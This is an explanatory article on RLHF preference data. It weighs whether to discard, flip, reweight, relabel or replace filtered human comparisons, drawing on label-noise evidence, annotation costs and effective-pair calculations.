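# Discarding or Repairing Filtered Human Preference Comparisons When Collection Is Costly

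## Preference comparisons and why some are filtered out

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements of which of two responses is better and use them to train language models toward answers that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Comparisons suit this work because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

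Many human preference judgements are unreliable. Some are plainly wrong, while others are choices between responses of nearly equal quality or reflect one side of a disagreement. Teams therefore filter their datasets before training, which discards comparisons they have already paid for. How much they lose depends on why each comparison looked bad.

### One preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response someone judged better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reprints a real example from HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic. A user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine to get in shape. The first response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the second is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The label favours the first,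 so it is called the chosen response and the second is called the rejected one. "Chosen" means only that a response was judged better than the other. Both responses may be correct, as Lambert points out, or both may be wrong.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain how Anthropic collected such pairs. Crowd workers chatted with a model about any text-based task they liked. At each turn they saw two candidate replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and marked how strongly they preferred it. The conversation then went on from there. Anthropic left out the comparisons with the weakest grade of preference and counted the others equally.

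More recent collections have several people compare each pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 pairs, for which three to five annotators worked independently on each pair. They used a six-point scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The scale has no midpoint, but annotators could also answer "Neither response is valid".

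### From the label to a training signal

A reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). To connect scores with human choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

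The score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the margin, m. Training a reward model means adjusting its scores to minimize the average, over all pairs, of the loss

L = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

A pair with a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.13. At a margin of −2, where the model scores the rejected response higher, the loss is 2.13. How strongly a pair pushes on the scores depends on the steepness of the loss curve, 1 − σ(m), which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at −2. If the model has learned from other pairs to rank a mislabelled pair correctly, with a score gap of 2, that pair therefore pushes the scores in the wrong direction, about seven times as hard as a correctly labelled pair with the same gap.

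Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model itself on the same pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss but replaces the score r(x, y) with β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where π is the probability the model now gives the response, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training began, and β is a constant. Training on a pair raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

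Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulated how much harm wrong labels do. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, corrupted the resulting labels at fixed rates, and trained a much smaller model with DPO on summarization and dialogue. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did harm only at 50%, where the labels are random. A noisy dataset can still be worth training on, so suspect pairs need not always be discarded.

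### Four reasons a pair looks bad

If a filter flags the running-routine pair, the worker may have preferred the question about a program but clicked the wrong button or misread the instructions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and interface faults as labelling errors. Task design can cause many such errors. In an early version of Anthropic's harmlessness collection, workers had to provoke the model into bad behaviour while picking the least harmful reply, and Bai and colleagues report that this confusing combination often led to errors.

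The pair may instead be a near-tie. Both responses are short questions that ask for roughly the same information, and when Wang, Zheng and colleagues averaged the margins from ten reward models, they got 0.0027. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that margin means a 50.07% chance of preferring the chosen response. But a small difference in quality can still be real. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, annotators rated responses individually and also compared them in pairs. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the comparisons still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

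People can also want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response goes through considerations in 356 words and the other answers in 53. Neither is mistaken, and a reader's choice depends mostly on how much they want to read. In the running routine example, one person may prefer the friendly "Sure" and another the more specific question.

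Finally, both responses may be poor, as when the user asks for a routine and neither response gives one. NVIDIA's annotators could choose "Neither response is valid" for pairs "so bad that trying to identify a winner is pointless". If a pair is poor but not that bad, its label can still be accurate. A model can learn something from seeing one bad answer ranked above another, but the pair doesn't show it a good answer.

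### What a single label leaves out

In all four cases, the stored record contains the same prompt, the same two responses, and a preference for the question about running. Asking more people can distinguish some of these cases. If nine of ten new annotators pick the question about a program, the original label was probably a mistake. If they split five to five, a near-tie and a division of taste remain equally plausible, because both correspond to a Bradley–Terry probability of one half. Distinguishing those two requires recording how strongly each annotator prefers a response. Votes of "slightly better" on each side suggest a near-tie, while votes of "much better" on each side suggest a division of taste, even though both sets average to zero. If both responses are poor, the votes can form any pattern unless annotators have a way to reject both.

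*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of preferences over text and speech, suggests that a single human judgement can carry little information. One human rating matched the full panel's winner 76–78% of the time on prompts where AI ratings put the two responses furthest apart, but only 49–52% of the time on prompts where the AI ratings were closest.

The worker may also have had no preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, take this idea from survey research, where people asked the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They propose checking for this by repeating an item in a later session, rewording it, or changing the order of presentation, but none of these checks can be done afterwards with only one stored label. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict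 on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They concede that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably rest on stable preferences, so the concern applies mainly to value-laden and ambiguous prompts.

### How common the problem is

The two older statistics that papers quote most often are agreement rates. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time on roughly 320 examples, which they suspected were harder than average. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group who had produced none of it agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

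Subtracting these agreement rates from 100% does not give the noise rate, even if every pair has one right answer. Suppose two people each answer wrongly with probability e, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 72.6% then implies that about 16% of labels are wrong, not 27%. For Anthropic's 63%, the same formula gives about 25%. The figure would be 37% only if the researchers were never wrong.

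*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) states that 20–40% of pairs in open datasets may be corrupted, and other papers repeat the range. The human part of that range appears to be a rate of disagreement between labellers, reported as a rate of error. One of the paper's sources, by Gao and colleagues, has a table of evidence with a single row for human labels, which gives a noise rate of 19–37%. The other rows concern AI judges and reward models. The human row cites *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which measured how often labellers, mostly graduate students, agreed with each other about answers to 80 test questions. They agreed 81% of the time counting only votes for a winner, and 63% including ties. Subtracting these figures from 100 gives exactly 19 and 37. The 20–40% range is best read as the share of labels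 that another judge might contest.

Most disagreements between annotators seem to come from taste or ambiguity rather than labelling mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA collection. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%. Overall, more than three quarters involved taste or ambiguity. Their "errors" category, at 14% and 24%, does not count labelling mistakes either, because it covers faults in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently. The samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, so the exact percentages are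 uncertain, but the overall pattern is evidence against the view that disagreement is just noise.

The preferred response can also depend on who judges the pair. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts judge each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which each group was unanimous and finds that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Agreement between two crowd workers therefore does not guarantee that experts would choose the same winner. The experts were not a reliable standard either, since two experts judging the same pair disagreed half the time.

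Some disagreement comes from how the question is asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, but 61.65% when they had to give one overall preference.

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Anthropic did not expect its workers to check facts, and they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. High agreement in a cleaned dataset does not prove accuracy either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* dropped outlying votes and disputed pairs, and removing that disagreement made a rise in measured agreement almost certain. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, rose from 0.489 to 0.878.

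### What can happen to a filtered pair

Discarding is the default, but a team has at least seven options for a flagged pair. For the running-routine example they look like this.

| Fate | What the team does with the pair | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Trains on it unchanged | The label is probably right and the filter wrong |
| Discard | Drops it and trains on the rest | The pair has too little value to justify a repair |
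| Flip | Makes the question about a program the chosen response, without asking anyone | The label is very probably wrong |
| Reweight | Keeps the label but counts it as, say, a third of a normal pair | The label is doubtful but still more likely right than wrong |
| Relabel | Shows the pair to another person or a model and stores the new judgement | A fresh look would settle the matter |
| Reuse in another form | Records it as a tie, or stores the split of votes | The tie or the dispute is itself informative |
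| Replace | Buys a new comparison, perhaps with a response that contains an actual running plan | The responses are the problem |

Whether to discard or repair a filtered comparison depends on which of the four faults it has. Flipping the label fully repairs a labelling mistake. In a near-tie, flipping replaces one arbitrary label with another, and in a genuine dispute it replaces one group's preference with the other's. If both responses are poor, changing the label does not provide a good one.

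NVIDIA handled tied comparisons differently in two of its datasets. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, it removed 10% of tasks because the votes were too far apart. It also excluded a further 22% of the samples because their votes averaged out to a tie, which discarded about 2,000 pairs that several people had already judged. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, it again left ties out of reward-model training but published them with the rest of the data, so other developers can still use them.

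## What a comparison costs to collect and to replace

NVIDIA could not recover the money it had spent on its tied pairs, whether or not it used them for training. It could still choose whether to spend more on them, and the cost of doing so depends on which parts of a pair a team has to buy again.

### The parts of the cost

A team pays for the prompt, the two generated responses and the human judgement. Quality control adds the expense of instructions, annotator training, trial rounds, extra annotators and staff to check the work. Waiting for data may also delay model training.

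Generating the responses is usually cheap. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had a small open model write about 105,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate replies, and a larger one judge them. At commercial prices, the writing cost $15.56 and the judging $1,052.67. At a much larger scale, generation can become too expensive. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Skywork assembled 40 million public preference pairs. They first tried to replace the old responses with newly generated ones, but could not afford it.

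The cost of quality control is easy to underestimate. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying crowd workers £9 an hour to label 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech. Of the £312 total, £162 went to the main round of labelling, £72 to a test and a pilot, and £78 to the platform's fee. Labelling a comment is simpler than comparing two responses, but a preference project has the same kinds of overhead.

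### Why the money already spent should not count

By the time a filter flags a pair, the team has already paid to collect it. That money is a sunk cost, which no later choice can recover. The team can still decide how much more to spend, because relabelling the pair and replacing it cost different amounts.

| Part of the cost | To relabel the pair | To replace the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing | Nothing, if the team reuses the prompt |
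| Responses | Nothing | One or two new responses |
| Judgement | One or more new judgements | One or more new judgements |
| Quality control | Checks on the new label | Checks on the new pair, which the filter may also reject |
| Delay | Time to find a reviewer | Time to generate, judge and filter again |

Suppose the team paid P for the pair. Each option then has a further cost F and a training value V, which depends on the number of effective pairs it yields, meaning how many error-free pairs would carry the same information. The team ends up with V − F − P. Since P is the same for every option, the best option is the one with the largest V − F.

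A team that keeps a harmful pair because it cost $20 is mistakenly counting P, the money already spent. The opposite mistake is to treat discarding as free because that money is gone anyway. Discarding requires no further spending, so F is zero, but the team loses whatever the model could still learn from the pair. The original price is useful only for estimating what a new pair would cost.

### Published prices for human judgements

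Papers most often quote a cost of $0.67 per human preference label. The figure comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a study of Reddit post summaries. Lee's team multiplied Google Cloud's list price for classification work, about $0.11 per 50 words, by the 304 words in an average post with two summaries. This estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher price of experts. Later papers have made it sound firmer. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) describes it as what the labels cost Lee's team, and *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) repeats the calculation for its own human baseline.

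Liu and colleagues collected comparisons for Skywork at a reported cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months. If the most expensive pairs also took the longest, $0.70 for five minutes is $8.40 an hour. Some of the paper's authors also annotated without pay, so a company buying the same work might well pay more.

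Estimates from 2026 are higher. Banerjee and colleagues price newly commissioned data at $1.30 per pair. They derived this figure from an Anthropic project in which crowd workers tried to provoke harmful replies, dividing its labour cost of at least $60,000 by the number of examples. Lambert estimates that human preference data costs at least $1 per prompt, and sometimes more than $10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives $2–5 per comparison with three annotators but cites no source.

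Much of the spread comes from reading time and hourly pay. The TikTok labels cost about $0.08 each because a comment takes seconds to read. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators compared two long responses to deliberately difficult questions, and an ordinary choice between them took 419 seconds. At the TikTok study's wage of about $12 an hour, each choice would cost about $1.40.

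Experts cost far more. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026 and $170 for another specialism. At those rates, the seven minutes that those long comparisons took would cost about $47 for an attorney and $20 for the other specialist. These costs are calculated from pay and reading time because laboratories seldom publish what they pay per label.

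The laboratory pays more than the expert earns, because agencies take a share. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI laboratories, pays its contractors about two thirds of its revenue, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). At that ratio, a judgement that earns the expert $20 costs the laboratory about $30.

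The same document put Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, of which about $560 million (91%) came from companies that build foundation models. Lazarus (2026) reported in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that by July the company was claiming $2 billion in annual recurring revenue. China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes report relayed in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. All these sums include other work, such as written answers, model evaluations and training environments, so they show the size of the market for human data but not how much is spent on comparisons.

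### Cost per usable pair

If a team buys N pairs at price c and discards a share f of them, it pays cN and keeps (1 − f)N. Each usable pair has therefore cost

c / (1 − f).

| Price per label | Discard share | Cost per usable pair | Cost of 10,000 usable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | 20% | $0.88 | $8,750 |
| $0.70 | 40% | $1.17 | $11,667 |
| $20 | 20% | $25.00 | $250,000 |
| $20 | 40% | $33.33 | $333,333 |

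Replacing a discarded pair also costs c/(1 − f), because new pairs go through the same filter. A team that discards 20% of 10,000 expert pairs bought at $20 each needs 2,000 replacements at $25 each, or $50,000. If it discards 40%, it needs 4,000 at $33.33 each, or about $133,000, which is 2.7 times as much. With $0.70 labels, the replacements would cost $1,750 and about $4,700, which may be less than the cost of the staff time needed to design a careful repair.

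A 40% discard share is not extreme. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends discarding any pair on which fewer than 70% of annotators agree. With three annotators and two possible answers, agreement is either 100% or 67%, so the rule removes every pair without a unanimous vote. If each annotator is independently wrong 16% of the time, the rate implied by the agreement between OpenAI's labellers, all three agree on about 60% of pairs (0.84³ + 0.16³). At the guide's $2–5 per comparison, each usable pair then costs $3.35–8.38.

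The formula needs adjusting if the new batch differs from the old one. Lambert expects teams to throw out a larger share of the early batches in a contract, while buyer and vendor are still refining the instructions, so a replacement bought later may have a better chance of being kept. But if the filter mostly flags long and difficult pairs, their replacements will cost more than the average c.

The cost of a usable pair also depends on when the filter runs. Let a be the cost of a pair before the filter, b the cost after it, and f the fraction of pairs the filter rejects. Each usable pair then costs a/(1 − f) + b, because the team pays b only for pairs that pass. Suppose two responses cost $0.01, an expert judgement costs $20, and the filter rejects 40% of pairs. A usable pair costs $33.35 if the filter runs after the judgement and $20.02 if it runs before.

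Before annotators label a pair, a filter can detect that both responses are poor or that they are nearly the same, but it cannot detect a wrong label. Liu and colleagues repeatedly encountered near-ties like the running-routine pair. They had AI models tag each pair for objectivity and likely controversy, and sent the clearer pairs to their annotators first.

The number of pairs can also exceed the number of judgements. In the study with the 419-second comparisons, annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds per item. The researchers made an additional pair from each disliked passage, for an average of 10.4 pairs per item, or about 44 seconds of human time per pair. Discarding one of those pairs loses little, but a team that discards the whole item because the overall preference looks wrong loses about ten pairs.

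### When replacement is slow or impossible

The calculation so far assumes that new pairs can be bought, but Lambert describes a market in which they often cannot, at least not soon. Buyers have to book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and vendors put large or prestigious customers first. A small contract, worth about $500,000, might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. A team that finishes filtering in week seven has to negotiate again to get replacements.

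Even a team with its own annotators has to wait for replacements. If a team discarded 20,000 of 100,000 pairs and the filter again removed a fifth of the new ones, it would need 25,000 new judgements to replace them, which would take ten weeks at Skywork's pace of about 2,500 a week. The delay can also cost money. If waiting two weeks for 2,000 replacements costs a team $50,000, that adds $25 to each, doubling the cost of a usable expert pair from $25 to $50.

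Some pairs cannot be replaced at any price. A customer who made a comparison during a private conversation may have left or may refuse to take part again. A hospital's specialists may have given a project a fixed number of hours. The model that wrote the responses may be out of service, or so far behind the current one that new comparisons of its answers would be of little use. For such pairs, the team can choose between repairing and discarding without considering replacement.

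### Cheap AI labels

An AI model can also judge which of two responses is better, at a small fraction of the human price. Lee and colleagues put the cost per comparison at $0.06 with GPT-4 in 2023, which covers asking the model twice with the responses in swapped order. At the GPT-4o rates listed in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning*, the same two requests would have cost about half a cent by late 2024.

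| Source | Task | Human label | AI label | Human price ÷ AI price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Reddit summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, February 2025 | School mathematics | No figure of their own | $0.0011 | – |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | Helpfulness | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 127 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | Summarization | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 67 |
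| Lambert, 2026 | General | $1 to over $10 | Under $0.01 | Over 100 |

The AI prices differ mainly because the models handle different amounts of text. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $2.50 per million tokens (the word fragments providers charge for), so $0.0011 bought about 440 tokens. Banerjee and colleagues took 32 votes on every pair, and their price includes writing the conversation. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning*, GPT-4o scored each response three times, at about $0.014 per pair.

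At a cent each, AI judgements on 100,000 pairs cost $1,000, the same as 50 expert labels at $20 each. A team can therefore afford a second opinion on its whole dataset. The decision to replace a human label with an AI one then depends on whether the AI label is good enough, and hardly at all on its price.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic pairs by spending equal sums on each and training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Synthetic data gave better results at every budget up to $1,000, which bought only 769 human pairs. But its benefit levelled off after a few hundred dollars, and one model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models exceeded their best synthetic results on helpfulness, but none did on summarization.

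The study also tested mixtures on a $13,000 budget, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data. On average, the mixtures almost never beat the better of the two pure sources. That is discouraging for a team that hopes to fill gaps in a human dataset with synthetic pairs. However, the synthetic pairs had new prompts and new responses, all written by one small model, and using AI verdicts on existing pairs might give different results. The study also relied on an AI judge to decide which model won.

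AI and human labels contain different kinds of error. Lambert calls human data noisy but low in bias, and synthetic data low in noise but high in bias. If three people are each independently wrong 16% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 7% of the time. Repeated votes help much less with an AI judge that favours long answers, because it will favour them again on the next vote. In Lee and colleagues' summarization test, a single AI judgement agreed with the human label 78.0% of the time. Averaging 16 judgements sampled with more randomness lowered agreement to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the amount of randomness.

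The accuracy of AI labels also depends on the subject. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that gpt-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, labelled problem-solving prompts much less accurately than open questions. But Liu and colleagues found that newer models with search and code execution were more reliable than human annotators on mathematics and code. When they compared labelling methods with their carefully checked human labels, the gap between AI and people was widest on subjective pairs.

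| Way of labelling | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI shown similar human-labelled pairs | 93% | 84% |

The people who made the reference labels had used AI tools, which probably favours the last two rows. But the advantage also appeared in training. After eight rounds of filtering and correcting the data, a reward model scored 83.0 when humans guided the process and 74.5 when they did not, compared with 72.2 on the uncorrected data. The AI judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may need less help, especially where an answer can be checked.

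The Skywork project also used its human labels to show the AI judges which responses to prefer. Liu and colleagues give an example with a budget of $50,000, where human labels cost $0.50 each and guided AI labels cost $0.05 each. The team could buy either 100,000 human labels, or 50,000 human labels plus 500,000 guided AI labels. Under the second plan, discarding a sound human label also removes an example that could have guided the AI labels on similar pairs.

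## Calculating whether to keep, discard, flip, relabel or replace

Besides the price of relabelling and replacing pairs, a team needs to know how much each option adds to training. It can compare the options by using one formula to convert each version of the dataset into an equivalent number of error-free pairs, called effective pairs. The choice then depends mainly on flag precision, the share of flagged pairs whose label is wrong.

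### How much a noisy pair is worth

If 2,500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, they cancel 2,500 correct ones, leaving a net signal of 5,000. But the dataset is less useful than 5,000 error-free pairs, because the labels that cancel out still add random variation to the training signal.

The Bradley–Terry model shows how much less. Let Δ be the true difference in score between responses A and B. An error-free annotator prefers A with probability σ(Δ), which for a small difference is about 1/2 + Δ/4. If random errors reverse a share e of the labels, the probability that the label favours A becomes

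(1 − e)σ(Δ) + eσ(−Δ) ≈ 1/2 + (1 − 2e)Δ/4.

The errors shrink the label's lean toward the better response to 1 − 2e of its former size. They hardly change the random scatter, because a choice that is close to 50:50 has a standard deviation of about 1/2 with or without errors. Averaging N labels reduces that scatter to 1/(2√N), so the ratio of lean to scatter is (1 − 2e)Δ√N/2. For M error-free labels the ratio is Δ√M/2. The two are equal when

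M = N(1 − 2e)².

| Noise rate | Effective pairs in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 |
| 5% | 8,100 |
| 10% | 6,400 |
| 16% | 4,624 |
| 25% | 2,500 |
| 40% | 400 |
| 50% | 0 |

The agreement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic imply the rates of 16% and 25%. On this measure, such datasets have lost more than half their information before anyone filters them.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, arrived at the same factor by another route. They studied a version of DPO that corrects its loss for a known rate of random flips, and proved a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. The limit is proportional to

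1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Because the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of n, making up for a factor of 1/(1 − 2e) takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. At a noise rate of 25% that is four times as many, so 10,000 noisy pairs again match 2,500 clean ones. The proof concerns a simplified model whose training data cover the relevant features well. It supports the general scaling more than the exact count for a large language model.

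Effective pairs measure information, and a model's quality doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to their number. The first ten percentage points of noise remove 36% of the effective pairs, but in simulations by Gao and colleagues, win rate fell far less at such low noise rates. A model with plenty of data can lose a third of it and perform nearly as well. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking the options than for predicting how much the model will improve.

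### A worked example

Suppose a team has 10,000 pairs, of which 2,500 have the wrong label, and a filter has flagged 2,000 of them. If flag precision is 80%, then 1,600 of the flagged labels are wrong, which leaves 900 wrong labels among the 8,000 unflagged pairs. If precision is 40%, then 800 of the flagged labels are wrong, which leaves 1,700 among the unflagged pairs. A filter that picked pairs at random would have a precision of 25%, so even the weaker filter is better than chance.

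Discarding the flagged pairs at 80% precision leaves 8,000 pairs with a noise rate of 900/8,000, or 11.25%. This gives 8,000 × (1 − 0.225)² = 4,805 effective pairs. Relabelling here means replacing each flagged label with a new judgement that is wrong 5% of the time.

| Option | Wrong labels, 80% precision | Effective pairs | Wrong labels, 40% precision | Effective pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
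| Discard 2,000 | 900 | 4,805 | 1,700 | 2,645 |
| Flip 2,000 | 1,300 | 5,476 | 2,900 | 1,764 |
| Relabel 2,000 | 1,000 | 6,400 | 1,800 | 4,096 |

With the better filter, discarding a fifth of the data nearly doubles its value, and flipping those pairs instead increases it more at no extra cost. With the weaker filter, flipping is the worst option, and discarding is only slightly better than doing nothing.

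Discarding helps at 40% precision even though 60% of the flagged labels are right. If kept at full weight, the 2,000 flagged labels add a net signal of only 400 (1,200 right minus 800 wrong) but as much variance as any other 2,000 labels.

### Break-even flag precision

Flipping every label in the flagged group corrects the wrong ones but makes the right ones wrong. If the filter's precision is p, meaning that a fraction p of the flagged labels are wrong, flipping changes the group's noise rate from p to 1 − p. It therefore improves the labels only when p is above 50%.

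Beating 50% is enough to make flipping better than keeping, but not better than discarding. At 55% precision, the flipped group would still have a noise rate of 45%, and its faint signal would not justify the scatter it adds. To see where the line falls, take N pairs with a lean of u = 1 − 2e and add a small group of n pairs with a lean of v. The number of effective pairs becomes

(Nu + nv)² / (N + n) ≈ Nu² + n(2uv − u²),

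which is an increase only if v is greater than u/2. A small group therefore deserves full weight only if its labels lean toward the right answer at least half as strongly as the rest of the data.

Solving the worked example exactly shows that keeping the flagged pairs is best if precision is below about 37%, discarding them is best between 37% and 67%, and flipping them is best above 67%. These thresholds depend on the dataset. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 labels were wrong, discarding would beat keeping once precision exceeded about 29%, because weak labels do more harm to a cleaner dataset. Flipping the whole group could not help in that case, since at most half of the 2,000 flagged labels could be wrong.

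### Discarding as a hedge

Keeping, discarding and flipping amount to giving the flagged pairs a weight of 1, 0 or −1. A team that knows the noise rate of each group can do better with a weight in between. The best weight for the flagged pairs, relative to the others, is v/u, and with that weight the effective pairs of the two groups simply add up:

8,000u² + 2,000v².

At 40% precision, the flagged group has a lean of 0.2 and the rest has a lean of 0.575, so the best weight for flagged pairs is about 0.35 and the total is 2,725. At 80% precision, the flagged group has a lean of −0.6 and the best weight is about −0.77, which means flipping each flagged pair and counting it as roughly three quarters of a normal one. The total is then 5,525.

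Because the formula squares v, a correctly weighted group never has a negative value, and its value is zero only if exactly half its labels are wrong. Discarding is therefore never better than correct weighting, but it protects a team that doesn't know its filter's precision.

Discarding can provide this protection while losing few effective pairs. At 40% precision, it gives up 80 of the 2,725 effective pairs that ideal weighting would yield, and at 80% it gives up 720 of 5,525. If a team thinks the two precisions are equally likely, discarding would leave it with 3,725 effective pairs on average, and flipping with 3,620. Discarding comes out ahead because flipping loses more at 40% precision than it gains at 80%.

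Measuring the filter's precision is better than hedging. If the team knew which case it was in, it would flip at 80% and discard at 40%, for an average of about 4,060 effective pairs. The extra 335 are worth roughly 900 new pairs after the same filtering and discarding. A careful reviewer could almost certainly tell 80% from 40% by checking 100 flagged pairs, at a fraction of the cost of collecting those new pairs.

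### Relabelling or buying new pairs

Relabelling gives the most effective pairs in both cases, but it is the only option in the table that costs money, which the team could spend on new data instead.

Suppose a team buys 2,000 new pairs of the same quality as its old ones, runs the same filter on them, and treats the flagged ones the same way. The size of the dataset and the number of effective pairs both grow by 20%.

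At 80% precision, flipping is the best free option. Buying 2,000 new pairs raises the total from 5,476 to 6,571, a gain of 1,095. Relabelling the 2,000 flagged pairs raises it to 6,400, a gain of 924. Relabelling a pair therefore adds about 84% as much as buying a new one (924/1,095). If new expert pairs cost $20 each, relabelling is better value only if it costs less than about $17 per pair.

At 40% precision, discarding is the baseline. New pairs raise the total from 2,645 to 3,174, a gain of 529, while relabelling raises it to 4,096, a gain of 1,451. Relabelling a pair is therefore worthwhile at up to about 2.7 times the price of a new one, or $55. Relabelling is less attractive with the better filter because flipping has already corrected most of the labels a reviewer would correct.

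These limits depend heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. The table gives the highest price at which relabelling is worthwhile, as a multiple of the price of a new pair.

| Error rate of the new labels | 80% precision, compared with flipping | 40% precision, compared with discarding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.84 | 2.74 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 2.27 |
| 16% | 0.22 | 1.71 |
| 25% | Never pays | 0.93 |

A reviewer with the same 25% error rate as the original annotators would make the flipped labels worse, since only 20% of those are wrong. Majority votes are more accurate but multiply the cost. At 40% precision, a majority label from three people who each err 16% of the time is wrong about 7% of the time and is worth 2.6 new pairs. Since generating responses costs almost nothing, the three judgements cost about as much as three new pairs, slightly more than the label is worth.

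The comparison so far also favours relabelling because the reviewers are more accurate than the people who label the new pairs. If the same reviewers labelled 2,000 new pairs instead, a team at 40% precision could discard the flagged pairs, add the new ones, and again have 10,000 pairs with 1,800 wrong labels. That is 4,096 effective pairs, the same as relabelling gives. At 80% precision, flipping the old pairs and having the reviewers label 2,000 new ones would give about 7,050 effective pairs, against 6,400 for relabelling. Most of the benefit of relabelling comes from the more accurate reviewers, and the old pairs contribute little unless their prompts or responses are hard to replace.

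AI judges are so cheap that relabelling with them can be worthwhile even at low accuracy. At 40% precision, free relabelling beats discarding if fewer than about 36% of the new labels are wrong. At 80% precision, it beats flipping if fewer than 20% are wrong. These thresholds apply to the judge's error rate on the flagged pairs, which may be harder to judge than average.

### What the formula assumes

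The derivation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, but many real errors are not. If annotators tend to prefer the longer response even when it is worse, their mistakes all push the model toward longer responses, and buying more labels from them strengthens this bias. An AI judge with the same bias would put back the errors that the filter was supposed to remove.

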